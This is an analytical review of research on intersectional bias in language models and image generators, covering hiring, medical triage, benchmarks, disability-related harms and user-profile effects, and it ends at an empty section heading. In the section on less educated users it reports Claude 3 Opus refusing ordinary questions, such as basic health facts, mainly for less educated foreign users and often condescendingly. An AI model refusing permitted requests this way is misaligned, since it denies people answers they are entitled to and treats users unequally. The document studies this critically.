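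Names cause only part of this variation, and much of it is random. When changing the name altered the assessment's wording by an unusually large amount, running the model again with the same name also did so in 72% to 88% of cases. No group consistently did better or worse. The variation is unfair to individual applicants, but it is not harm to an intersectional subgroup, and testers can find it only by comparing versions of the same résumé.

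### What names and one-word answers leave out

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, notes that models may also associate names with social class. This especially complicates the evidence on interactions. If the Black men's names on a list suggest poorer backgrounds than the Black women's names, an effect of class will look like an interaction between race and gender. Religion can cause the same confusion. For example, one of the names Wilson and Caliskan used for Black men was Abdul. Randomising the other contents of the résumé, as An and colleagues did, can't separate race from whatever else a name suggests.

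The results also depend on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan gave every applicant the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans, and tried two ways of matching first names by frequency. The choice of matching method could change whether the models favoured Black or White names in most tests. They also found that shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the text, could raise the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%.

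An applicant called Demetrius loses the same number of points whether the model is reacting to race, class or an unfamiliar word, but the cause determines whether Black men with other names would also be penalized. Two studies using different names, models and scoring methods found a penalty for Black men, which is some evidence that it extends beyond particular names. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

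A model may also make different decisions in an audit than in actual use. Gao and colleagues limited answers to a single word and turned off reasoning in the GPT-5 models. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini about 80%, far more than most employers would interview. The gaps between groups at these acceptance rates may be larger or smaller than the gaps when only the top tenth of applicants get through.

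Leaving the final hiring choice to a person is not a dependable safeguard. The University of Washington describes an experiment in which 528 people chose between White, Black, Hispanic and Asian male job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. They showed little racial bias on their own but followed the system's recommendations when those were biased. Because all the candidates were men, the experiment can't show whether people would correct a bias that affected only Black men.

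A model can also show a small gap because it can't judge applicants' qualifications. Webster audited eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant from irrelevant experience. A model that gives every applicant nearly the same score will show almost no gap for any subgroup. A tester can check for this by including clearly unsuitable applicants, but Gao and colleagues report no such check for the models without significant gaps.

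### Identity labels in medical cases

Medical studies usually state the patient's identity outright instead of implying it with a name. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 emergency cases with the help of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They presented each case once without a label and 23 times with different labels, such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". Nine models answered four questions about every version: how urgent the case was, what tests the patient needed, where to treat them, and whether to recommend a mental health assessment.

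The labels had little effect on urgency scores, which rose by only 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1 for Black, unhoused, Native American and transgender patients. They had a much larger effect on mental health recommendations. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend an assessment for unhoused patients than for the same patients without a label.

A larger version, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, used 1,000 cases, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). It covered 32 labels and more than 1.7 million answers. A 2026 review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, reports that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that the problem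 persisted in GPT-5, which recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels. GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

Bias seems to be largest where clinical rules leave the most room for judgement. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening* reports more than 5.3 million decisions by language models about whether patients qualified for medical trials. Most identity labels changed the eligibility score by less than 0.05, and only homelessness had a clearly larger effect (−0.121). The effect of homelessness was −0.595 when the models judged whether patients would follow the treatment plan, a much looser question than eligibility.

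*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* (2026) applies the four-question test to OpenEvidence, using 100 emergency cases and 20 labels. Tens of thousands of American doctors use OpenEvidence every day, and it bases its answers on medical literature. It was consistent on urgency, tests and treatment, but it recommended mental health screening for 9% of unlabelled cases, 22% to 24% of cases with a transgender label, and 47% of cases with the label "Black transgender woman". An average for all transgender patients would understate the rate for Black transgender women.

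Those figures don't establish an interaction, because the study's abstract gives no rate for patients labelled only as Black. If that rate were 33%, the separate effects would add up to the observed 47% (33 + 23 − 9). If it were 9%, the same as for unlabelled patients, they would add up to only 23%, and the interaction would be 24 points.

The direction of the effect also varies. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, tested 12 models on 100 cases of dizziness, with 33 patient labels and ten repetitions. The models recommended mental health referrals less often for Black transgender women than for unlabelled patients, by 12.2 percentage points (95% interval 10.3 to 14.0). The difference from OpenEvidence's results could partly reflect different starting rates. OpenEvidence's rate for unlabelled patients was only 9%,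 so it couldn't have fallen by 12.2 points. The differences between patient groups shrank when the case notes pointed more clearly to a diagnosis.

Tessler and colleagues found that adding race made little difference for homeless patients. Referrals fell by 7.7 points for homeless patients and 9.1 points for Black homeless patients, with overlapping intervals.

### How much of the combined effect is additive

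*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for every combination tested, so readers can calculate the interactions. The researchers asked seven models to rate the urgency of real emergency patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5, presenting each patient once with each of the 12 combinations of two sexes and six racial categories. GPT-4o-mini showed one of the largest differences, with an average rating of 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women and 3.05 for White men, a difference of 0.66 levels before rounding.

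Most of that difference is additive, since the average effects of sex and race add up to 0.54 levels, about four-fifths of the total. The interaction is clearer elsewhere in the same model's results, where it rated White women 0.29 levels more urgent than White men but gave Black women and Black men the same average. The overall sex gap was 0.11 levels, which does not match the gap within either race.

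Single-attribute tests were still enough to flag the models that had a problem. Lee and colleagues tested all seven models with a plain prompt, and four of them again with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Across these 11 configurations, whenever the combined test found a significant difference, the separate test for sex or race had found one too. Twice, a single-attribute test detected a difference that the combined test missed. But with only about 190 patients, the study could easily have missed smaller interactions. Step-by-step reasoning generally reduced the differences, which is another reason to doubt that one-word audits predict how reasoning models behave.

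Most of these medical studies measure whether a label changes a recommendation, not which recommendation was right. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) measured errors directly by testing nine models on 2,364 questions from American medical licensing exams, with an added sentence giving the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by 2.37 points when the patient was described as homosexual, 1.10 when Catholic and 5.58 when both, which is 2.11 points more than the sum of the separate drops. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell less for patients described as both (0.59 points) than for those described only as homosexual (1.35) or only as Catholic (0.84).

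Testoni and Calixto tested nine models on homosexual patients who were Catholic, Muslim or atheist, which gives 27 combinations. They conclude that combining the two identities often does more harm than the sum of their separate effects, but their accuracy figures support this only under some assumptions. Accuracy fell by more than it did for either identity alone in 15 of the 27 combinations, but it fell by more than the two separate drops combined in only 8.

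That comparison may be too strict. Inserting any sentence about identity can lower accuracy, and most models did slightly worse even when the patient was described as heterosexual. Adding the drops for "homosexual" and "Catholic" therefore counts the effect of an extra sentence twice, although the combined version inserts only one. If the drop for "heterosexual" is subtracted once from that sum as an estimate of this effect, the combined drop exceeds the additive prediction in 17 of the 27 combinations. Many of the margins are well under a point, so chance could change either count.

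## Evidence from generated text and images, and from the filters that screen them

Most fairness benchmarks for language models consist of short test items about one attribute. To test combinations, researchers usually insert another identity word into an existing item and leave everything else unchanged, including the correct answer. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, give an example in which a college counsellor advises a man and a woman. The woman wants to major in maths, the man wants to switch from computer science to film, and the model must say who wants to major in a technical subject. When both people were described as Asian, a model that had answered the original item correctly chose the man instead.

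This method takes little effort and keeps the two versions comparable, but it can't by itself measure an interaction. An item about a gender stereotype makes no sense without gender, so inserting a race gives only the rates for gender alone and for gender plus race, which are two of the four needed. It is also hard to tell whether the identity or just the extra word changed the model's output.

### Swapped words and added markers

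*HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring interactions by running four versions of each sentence: the original, two with a different identity word swapped in each, and one with both words swapped. It tested 18 older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and counted any change in a model's output as bias. Swapping both words changed the output in 14.61% of cases. In 16.62% of those, neither swap alone had changed it, which suggests that single-attribute tests on the same sentences would have caught most of the rest.

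Even the 16.62% may overstate how often combined identities matter. In one example, GPT-3.5 classified a film review as positive or negative, and its answer changed only when both "people" became "trans women" and "British" became "Pakistani". But the trans women in that review are comedians and the Pakistanis are moviegoers, so nobody has both identities. In another example, one of the two swaps changes the description of a film from "cute" to "manly". Two swaps also alter a sentence more than one does, so they would change some extra answers even if the words had nothing to do with identity.

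*Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (2021), an earlier study of gender, disability and religion, found that single-category bias contributed to the scores for combined identities, but that those scores were hard to predict from it in individual cases.

Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models using Confidence Disparities*, measured how confident models are, not only whether they are right. They added 25 markers of attributes such as age, nationality and race to WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people identified by their occupations. Pairing each marker with two genders gave 50 combinations and 245,700 prompts. They compared how confidently models worked out whom the pronoun meant. The largest gap in confidence between groups was 40%, according to a summary of the study, *Investigating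 Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models via Coreference Confidence Disparities* (2025).

Khan and colleagues treat low confidence as a harm of omission, which arises when a group rarely appears in the training data. But the models also did poorly when the identity marker named a dominant group. Writers seldom state that a doctor is White, for instance, so the unusual wording may account for part of the effect. To separate the effect of identity from that of unusual wording, a tester needs a placebo word that makes the sentence equally odd but doesn't indicate an identity.

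### ComFair

Zhang and colleagues included a placebo test in their own benchmark, ComFair, which they published in October 2026. It contains 479,066 items with one or more added identities, each paired with its original, and covers four tasks:

- Recognition (246,050 items): the model says whether a sentence expresses a stereotype.
- Selection (119,002 items): the model picks an answer from a list, as in the counsellor example.
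- Continuation (39,795 items): the model continues a text that invites a stereotype.
- Conversation (74,219 items): the model replies to a similar text in a dialogue.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 inserted the words and rejected implausible results such as "child female employee". Experts then checked a tenth of the remaining items and passed 93.5% of those they checked. If the unchecked items are similar, about 31,000 of the 479,066 have a flaw, such as unnatural phrasing or a shift in meaning.

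Zhang and colleagues tested ten models and measured changes in both directions. In recognition and selection tasks, aggravation is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong after the insertion, and masking is the share of originally wrong answers that become correct. They call the latter "masking" because an improvement on the new item can conceal a failure on the old one. In continuation and conversation tasks, where answers aren't simply right or wrong, a judge gives each output a bias score from 0 to 100. For these tasks, aggravation is the average size of the increases in score, and masking is the average size of the decreases.

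The clearest contrast is in recognizing gender stereotypes. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged sentences that are stereotypes with the share of stereotypes the model flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Original | "White" added | "Black" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.471 | 0.353 | 0.641 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.501 | 0.387 | 0.669 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.576 | 0.507 | 0.649 |
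| GPT-5-mini | 0.653 | 0.700 | 0.801 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.626 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.851 | 0.849 | 0.861 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.891 |

Adding "White" to sentences containing gender stereotypes lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for recognising the stereotypes by 0.118, and adding "Black" raised it by 0.170. A benchmark that mentioned only gender would therefore misjudge the model's performance for both races. But the model did better on sentences about Black people, the opposite of what one would expect if disadvantages compounded.

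Zhang and colleagues report 40 recognition scores, across ten models, for adding a race to gender items or a gender to race items. Of these scores, 27 improved, 11 declined and two stayed the same. Adding "Black" or "female" never lowered a score. One possible reason is that these words make a model flag more sentences overall, including both real stereotypes and harmless sentences. In other tests, the direction of the results varies between models. *Moral Safety in LLMs* reports a net bias for Black men that ranges from −6.7 points for GPT-OSS-20B to +17.0 for Grok-4.1-Fast.

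A model's score can improve even when it makes many new errors. When Zhang and colleagues added "Black", Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34% of its originally correct answers wrong and 44% of its originally wrong answers right. If half of its original answers were correct, then out of every 100 answers, 17 would become wrong and 22 would become right, so accuracy would rise by five points even though 39 answers had changed.

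Qwen3-8B changed none of its answers in this test, but that isn't necessarily good, because a model that called every sentence a stereotype would be just as stable. Such a model would also score about 0.89 if 80% of the sentences were stereotypes. In the selection task, most models already had near-perfect scores, and adding a race to gender items or a gender to race items never changed a score by more than 0.027.

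### The placebo and the judges

As a placebo, Zhang and colleagues added the word "standing" to selection items in the same position as "White" or "Black". Across five models, "standing" lowered the F1 score by 0.008 on average, while "White" raised it by 0.025 and "Black" by 0.102. So the increases don't seem to come simply from adding a word.

This test is too limited to settle the matter. The average depends on three of the five models, since Qwen3-8B hardly reacted to any of the words and Qwen3-235B reacted slightly more to "standing" than to either race. The test also used only one neutral word, "standing", and another might have had a larger effect. GPT-5-mini reportedly gained 0.201 when "Black" was added, but it scored 0.988 on the gender items in the main selection results, where it could gain at most 0.012. The placebo test must therefore have used different items or different scoring,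 so its results may not explain the main ones.

In the continuation task, the results also depend on which model judges the outputs. When GPT-5.2 scored them, adding "White" to prompts about gender raised the bias score of all ten models, by 1.0 to 11.4 points, while adding "Black" raised it for six and lowered it for four. Human raters agreed with GPT-5.2 on the direction of 35 of the 40 changes they checked. Scores from a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, matched GPT-5.2's direction on 32 of the 40, but on only five of the eight that GPT-5.2 scored as decreases.

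These disagreements affect some conclusions more than others. Zhang and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores for six models. By those scores, "Black" reduced bias in all six, while by GPT-5.2's scores it increased bias in four of them. It is therefore uncertain whether mentioning that someone is Black makes the output more biased. But "White" led to a worse change than "Black" in all ten models according to both GPT-5.2 and the human raters, and in all six according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Models may respond more cautiously when a prompt mentions Black people, which a test of gender alone would not reveal.

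The level of bias is harder to determine than its direction. On the original gender items in the conversation task, human raters gave every model a higher bias score than GPT-5.2 did, and for most models the score was about twice as high. A developer checking whether bias was below some limit would have to correct for such differences between judges.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that adding identities often changes which models rank as fairest, but their published scores for race and gender show that such changes can be trivial. On gender items in the selection task, adding "Black" moves DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner from fourth to eighth place, though its score falls only from 0.968 to 0.956. In recognition, where the models' scores are much further apart, the same three models rank highest whether "White", "Black" or no word is added. A change in ranking matters only if the gap between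 the models is larger than chance would produce, and ComFair ran each item only once per model.

### Race, gender and class in BBQ

BBQ, the question set that Anthropic uses in its system cards, has a section that combines race with gender and another that combines race with social class. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, tests six models on both. In one question about race and class, security staff talk to Jesus Vazquez, a taxi driver, and Gary Walsh, a dentist, and the model has to say which of them was not involved in theft. The study uses only questions in which the two people differ on both attributes, 5,232 for race and gender and 2,880 for race and class. These are the shares of correct answers:

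| | Race and gender | Race and class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, five models | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| Ambiguous, Llama 3 8B | 24% | 46% |
| Disambiguated, five models | 84–93% | 69–75% |
| Disambiguated, Llama 3 8B | 74% | 67% |

The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma 3 and two versions of Gemini Flash. They almost always recognised that an ambiguous question about race and gender had no answer, but they made more mistakes when the question involved class. On questions about race and class that gave enough facts to answer, every model scored 10 to 18 percentage points higher when the right answer fitted a stereotype than when it contradicted one. For example, the models were more likely to be wrong when the facts showed that the dentist was the thief.

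This is good evidence of stereotyping but weak evidence about combinations of attributes. The taxi driver and the dentist differ in both ethnicity and class, so a wrong answer could come from either attribute or from the two together. BBQ also contains questions about two people who differ in only one of these attributes, such as two Hispanic people with different jobs. These could have served as the single-attribute comparison, but the study filtered them out.

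The study also reports that the pattern reverses for race and gender, with five of the six models doing better when the right answer contradicts a stereotype. That result is doubtful because the published table gives all six models bias scores for race and gender that are identical to their accuracy figures for answers that contradict a stereotype. The two columns measure different things, so one of them is probably a copying error.

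One of the study's fairness measures could hardly have detected a problem because, like the measure of Kearns and colleagues, it weights gaps by subgroup size. If the 30 subgroups (15 racial or ethnic labels for each of two genders) were equal in size, each would make up 3.3% of the questions, and the measure couldn't exceed 0.033 however badly a model treated one of them. It never exceeds 0.03 for any model. A measure based on ratios had the opposite problem, and was infinite in most of the tests because at least one subgroup received no favourable answers.

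The most useful addition is a test of repeated answers, which ComFair lacks. The researchers put 448 of the questions to each model 20 times. On the 112 ambiguous questions that implied wrongdoing, Llama 3 gave at least one stereotyped answer to all 112, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 12 and Claude Sonnet 4 to none. A model that stereotypes only once in 20 attempts would usually pass a test that asks each question once, but it could still harm many people if millions used it.

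### Disabled job candidates in generated conversations

Benchmarks with fixed answers can't show how a model writes about people in open-ended text. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked six models to assess a job candidate by writing a conversation between two hiring managers. Every candidate was 35 and had five years of relevant experience. The researchers varied the candidate's disability (blindness, cerebral palsy or autism), gender, nationality and caste to make 47 profiles. Each model wrote five conversations per profile for a teaching job and five for a software job, for a total of 2,820 across the six models.

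GPT-5 then checked every conversation for eight kinds of harm. Five concern disability specifically, such as treating the candidate as childlike or assuming that technology must "fix" them. The other three can affect anyone with a marginalised identity:

- Inspiration porn presents someone as inspiring because of their identity and not their qualifications.
- Superhumanisation credits someone with extraordinary talent or resilience because of their identity.
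- Tokenism values someone mainly for improving an organisation's diversity.

Disability alone was enough to produce harm in almost every conversation. Of the conversations about disabled candidates, 99.7% contained at least one of the eight harms. The five disability measures were already so high that adding gender or caste could hardly raise them further, so Phutane and colleagues compared combined identities on the other three. When the candidate was disabled, Dalit, and a woman or transgender, inspiration porn and tokenism each rose by 51% compared with disability alone, and superhumanisation by 10%. Adding dominant identities, such as being a man or a Brahmin, raised the three measures by only 6% on average. These are relative changes, so a rise of 50% could mean a change from 40% of conversations to 60%.

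The results for individual models are the strongest evidence for an interaction. These are the changes in the average of the three measures, compared with candidates for whom the prompt gave only a disability:

| Model | Woman or transgender | Dalit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | −9% | +29% |
| GPT-4.1 | −4% | −4% | +15% |
| Gemini 2.5 | −7% | +13% | +30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −8% | −17% | +38% |
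| OLMo 2 7B | +33% | +23% | +53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +20% | −10% | +51% |

In every model except OLMo 2, the change from adding both identities is larger than the sum of the changes from adding each one. With DeepSeek-V3, adding only gender or only caste to disability produced fewer of these harms than disability alone, but adding both produced 38% more. A tester who added them only separately would have had no reason to expect that increase.

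Inspiration porn shows the same pattern across all six models. It rose by 4% when gender was added, fell by 3% when caste was added, and rose by 51% when both were added. The separate effects on the other two measures are uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. For superhumanisation, adding caste reportedly causes a 20% increase, and then adding gender causes a further 37%. These would compound to a 64% increase, but the reported increase for both is 10%.

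Another possible explanation is that gender affects the models' responses more in an Indian setting, whatever the candidate's caste. Prompts that gave a caste also set the recruiting in India, while prompts that gave only a disability, or a disability and a gender, named no country. Profiles of disabled women in India with no stated caste would separate the two explanations, but the study included none. Caste does seem to have some effect of its own, since disabled Dalit candidates faced more tokenism and inspiration porn than disabled Brahmin candidates, who were also in India.

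GPT-5, the judge, could also have exaggerated the increase. It achieved fairly good F1 scores of 0.78 to 0.88 against human labels on 60 conversations that Phutane and colleagues set aside for checking. But if GPT-5 was more likely to label a conversation as tokenism when it mentioned caste, that bias alone would create part of the interaction, and overall scores can't rule this out. A better check would compare GPT-5's labels with human labels separately for each combination of identities.

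People also had trouble agreeing on some of these harms. Phutane and colleagues measured agreement between three annotators on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement started at 0.37 and reached 0.71 after two rounds of discussion. By then the annotators agreed closely about inspiration porn (0.92) but much less about technoableism, the idea that technology must fix a disability (0.48). The finding that inspiration porn increases with combined identities is therefore better supported than the near-universal rate of technoableism.

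### Why the toxicity filters flagged nothing

Phutane and colleagues ran the conversations through four common filters: OpenAI's moderation tool, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, Perspective API and Detoxify. No conversation reached their flagging threshold of 0.3 on any of the four.

Some of the text was plainly discriminatory. In one conversation, OLMo 2 wrote that a candidate's blindness and identity as a Dalit woman could cause major problems at the interview and in daily work. Other examples were much milder, such as GPT-4.1's remark that candidates with the right tools can be as productive as anyone else, which was counted as technoableism. Neither example contains the insults, threats or hateful language that toxicity filters mainly screen for. The filters missed OLMo 2's politely worded reason not to hire someone, although such a reason can harm a job applicant more than a rude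 word can.

This failure is only weak evidence against single-axis evaluation. The filters missed the harms to candidates with only a disability just as completely as they missed the harms to disabled Dalit women. A single-axis test of disability with suitable measures would have exposed the main problem, since nearly every conversation about a disabled candidate contained a harm. Combinations of identities affect the size and kind of harm, but the more urgent need here was a filter that could recognise the harm at all.

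Phutane and colleagues trained a small version of Llama 3.1 on GPT-5's labels to detect harms such as technoableism in conversations about job candidates. The model is not ready to block text automatically. On the 60 conversations set aside for checking, it was right about technoableism only 62% of the time. The measures also flag many conversations about candidates without disabilities. When the prompt stated that the candidate had no disability and gave no other identity, 43% of the conversations still contained at least one of the harms, partly because the managers remarked that they would save money on accommodations. A filter that blocked everything these measures flag would remove almost all the conversations about disabled candidates, along with many about other people. The model would be more useful for comparing language models than for screening their output.

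### Combined identities in generated images

Image generators can misrepresent combined groups in the same ways, but testing them is harder because a generated person has no stated identity. In *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024) compared the people that the image generator Stable Diffusion drew in different occupations with the images in its training data. They collected more than 1.8 million training images covering over 150 occupations. The audit concerned gender, so it can't show whether, for example, Black women were missing from an occupation in which women as a whole were well represented.

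Friedrich and colleagues also developed a correction called Fair Diffusion. For each image, the program randomly steers the generator either towards "female" and away from "male", or the reverse. If both directions are equally likely, about half of the firefighters should look like women. Steering by gender alone doesn't guarantee gender balance within each race, and opposite imbalances in different races could cancel out, so separate checks of gender and race could miss them. Separate random choices for race and gender should in theory give every combination an equal share of the images, but Friedrich and colleagues warn that several attributes can interfere with one another.

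To check the result, they used a classifier to count how many generated people appeared to have each attribute. This can introduce an intersectional error of its own. Suppose a generator produced equal numbers of men and women at every skin tone, and a tester counted them with a classifier that had the error rates of Face++ in *Gender Shades*. The classifier would mistake 34.5% of the darker-skinned women for men but only 0.7% of the darker-skinned men for women. The tester would conclude that women made up 33% of the darker-skinned people and 47% of the lighter-skinned ones, and would report a bias that didn't exist. Newer classifiers may be much more accurate, but a tester would have to measure their errors for each combination of skin tone and gender before trusting the count.

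## Evidence from users and from incident reports

The studies of hiring, medicine and generated text looked at the identities of people the model described or judged. A chatbot may also give some of its users worse answers to the same question because of who they seem to be.

### Less educated users from abroad

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this by putting a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. One described a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate, and another described a Russian villager with little schooling and broken English. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B answered 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

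One experiment crossed education with country. The two biographies for each country shared the same hobbies and had very similar wording. These are the percentages of correct answers to the science questions:

| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| Educated, US | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Educated, Iran | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Less educated, US | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
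| Less educated, Iran | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude did slightly worse for the less educated American than for the educated one, and no worse for the educated Iranian. Adding those separate effects predicts 92.4% for the less educated Iranian, but Claude scored 69.3%, 23.1 points lower. GPT-4's results hardly changed with any of the biographies. Single-axis averages would have revealed Claude's problem but not which users it affected. The averages are 82% for Iranians and 93% for Americans, which wrongly suggests that educated Iranians also get worse answers.

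Each row of the table is based on one biography, and Llama 3's scores show why that is a reason for caution. Llama 3 scored 67.4% for the table's educated American but 89.1% and 90.2% for two others in a separate experiment, so details other than education and country can apparently shift a score by more than 20 points. The evidence for Claude's extra drop is stronger. On the science questions, the drop reappeared with other biographies, at about 9 points for both Iranian and Chinese users. On TruthfulQA it was inconsistent, with Claude's accuracy for less educated foreigners ranging from 8.7 points below the additive prediction to 4.6 points above it.

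The pattern in Claude's refusals is starker. Across all the experiments, it declined to choose an answer for 3.3% of questions from educated Americans, 3.0% from less educated Americans, 3.8% from educated foreigners and 10.9% from less educated foreigners. A single-axis test that started from an educated American and changed one trait at a time would have shown almost no effect, while one that compared education levels across Americans and foreigners combined would have shown refusals doubling from 3.5% for educated users to 7.0% for less educated users.

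In some of these refusals, Claude withheld ordinary health information that it gave to all other users, such as when ovulation usually occurs in the menstrual cycle. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% for educated users.

Role-play may explain part of this. In several of the replies the researchers quote, Claude wrote as if it were the villager, in broken English and with remarks about "my village". The prompt joined the biography to the question, so the model may have treated the biography as a character to play. The biographies were also caricatures, as they acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way.

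All three models date from 2024 or earlier. A related study, *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), examined the explanations that models give to students with Indian and American profiles. One of its experiments used GPT-4o-mini, also a 2024 model, and added gender, income, caste and disability to the profile one after another. The study reports larger gaps than the separate effects predict. A cumulative sequence can't establish that by itself, because the gap would also grow at every step if the effects merely added up. Rahul and colleagues identified the same flaw in other audits.

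### Financial advice in India

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o to requests for financial advice from invented Indian users. Every prompt made the same request and changed only the description of the user. The model gave advice and estimated each user's wealth, income and savings before and after following it. One set of 1,404 prompts varied gender together with age, education, employment and residence. A second set of 7,020 added caste, and a third set of 23,310 crossed gender with district.

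In the first set, the model's assumed starting amount was 60.1% higher for men than for women, and its predicted final amount was 46.8% higher. With caste added, the gap in final amounts was 49.4%. The model also predicted that users from the Scheduled Castes, the official category for Dalits, would end up with 114,000 rupees less than users from the General category, which covers castes outside India's main affirmative-action groups.

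These are separate effects. Mahajan calls the benchmark intersectional, but the regressions estimate one effect for gender and one for each caste category, with no interaction term. The published caste gaps for men and women do allow a rough calculation of average wealth after the advice, in thousands of rupees:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| General | 284.9 | 176.5 |
| Scheduled Castes | 169.3 | 115.6 |

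Dalit women have the least wealth, about 41% of what General men have. Their figure would be 60.9 if the two penalties added up and 104.9 if they multiplied. On either scale, the combined disadvantage is smaller than the separate penalties predict. The medians show the same pattern. After the advice, the median man's total resources were 25,000 rupees above the median woman's in the General category and 5,000 above in the Scheduled Castes. Mahajan gives no margin of error for the difference between the caste gaps, so the size of this interaction is uncertain.

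The gender gap varied far more with age. In the prompts that mentioned caste, the gap in final resources was −2.0% at age 18, 2.6% at 25, 3.1% at 30 and 72.6% at 70. The headline figure of 49.4% averages over these ages, so it overstates the gap for the three younger ages and understates it for 70-year-olds.

Age also undermines one of the benchmark's main conclusions. When the prompt named the user's district, the final gender gap was only 7.9%, and Mahajan concludes that geographic detail makes the model rely less on gender. But every user in the district prompts was 25. (The text says this restriction applied to the caste prompts, but that doesn't fit the counts, since 2 genders × 3 employment categories × 5 education levels × 777 districts already makes 23,310, which leaves no room for a second age.) In the first set of prompts, the gap at age 25 was already just 3.6%, based on 54 pairs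 of users, so the comparison is not good evidence that naming the district reduced the gap. With only 15 pairs per district, differences between districts are mostly too noisy to interpret.

How much of this is harm is also debatable. The users are invented and have no true wealth, so the estimates show what the model assumes but not how often it is wrong. Indian women and Dalits also do own less on average. The advice is more troubling. The model steered women more often towards cautious saving, self-help groups and work from home, and men more often towards investment and business. It mentioned government schemes to 71% of Scheduled Caste users and 34% of General users, which could help those who qualify and patronise those who don't.

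### Changing only the user's name

A name reveals much less about a user than a biography does, but ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats in 2024. The OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the name alone changes the answer. The researchers gave six OpenAI models the first messages of real conversations and varied the user's name to signal two genders and four races. GPT-4o then judged whether the difference between two answers fitted a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor. Because answers also vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes, in which John is advised to become a nurse.

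For gender, the rate was below 0.1% for every model in a random sample of chats. Stories had the highest rate, above 2% for GPT-3.5. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race.

The study does report combinations, comparing women's and men's names within each race. It finds that harmful gender stereotypes are most common for White-sounding names and least common for Asian-sounding ones. The effect of gender therefore depends on race, which is an interaction. Comparisons within one race leave out racial stereotypes, so this result doesn't show that White women fare worst overall. *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (SmarterArticles, 2026) quotes a 2024 Stanford audit of advice about named people, in which Black women's names got the worst outcomes. Separate penalties for race and gender could produce that ranking, so it doesn't show an interaction.

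GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes had a correlation of 0.86 with average human ratings, compared with 0.75 for stereotypes about Asian people, 0.67 for Black people and 0.34 for Hispanic people. These figures cover gender and race separately, so they don't measure how well it judged stereotypes about, say, Hispanic women.

At first, the judge also called almost any difference harmful when Eloundou and colleagues told it which group had received which answer, and it often did so again after they swapped the groups. They solved this by hiding the groups from the judge. Mahajan's study found bias in 93% to 99% of the male–female pairs at every level of employment and almost every level of education, rates too uniformly high to show which subgroup is worse off. The same swap would be a useful check on that study's judge.

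The low rates in OpenAI's study are compatible with the large drops Poole-Dayan and colleagues found. OpenAI's test changed only the user's name, not the message, so it misses any bias triggered by how people write or what they ask about. ChatGPT also presents a stored profile to the model as information from the user, with an instruction to ignore it unless it is relevant, which should discourage role-play. The study covered only English and left out age and class, but its method would work with any profile. A tester could replace the name with "I am a Dalit woman and I am deaf" and compare the responses with those for profiles that mention only one or two of these attributes.

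### Combined identities in incident reports

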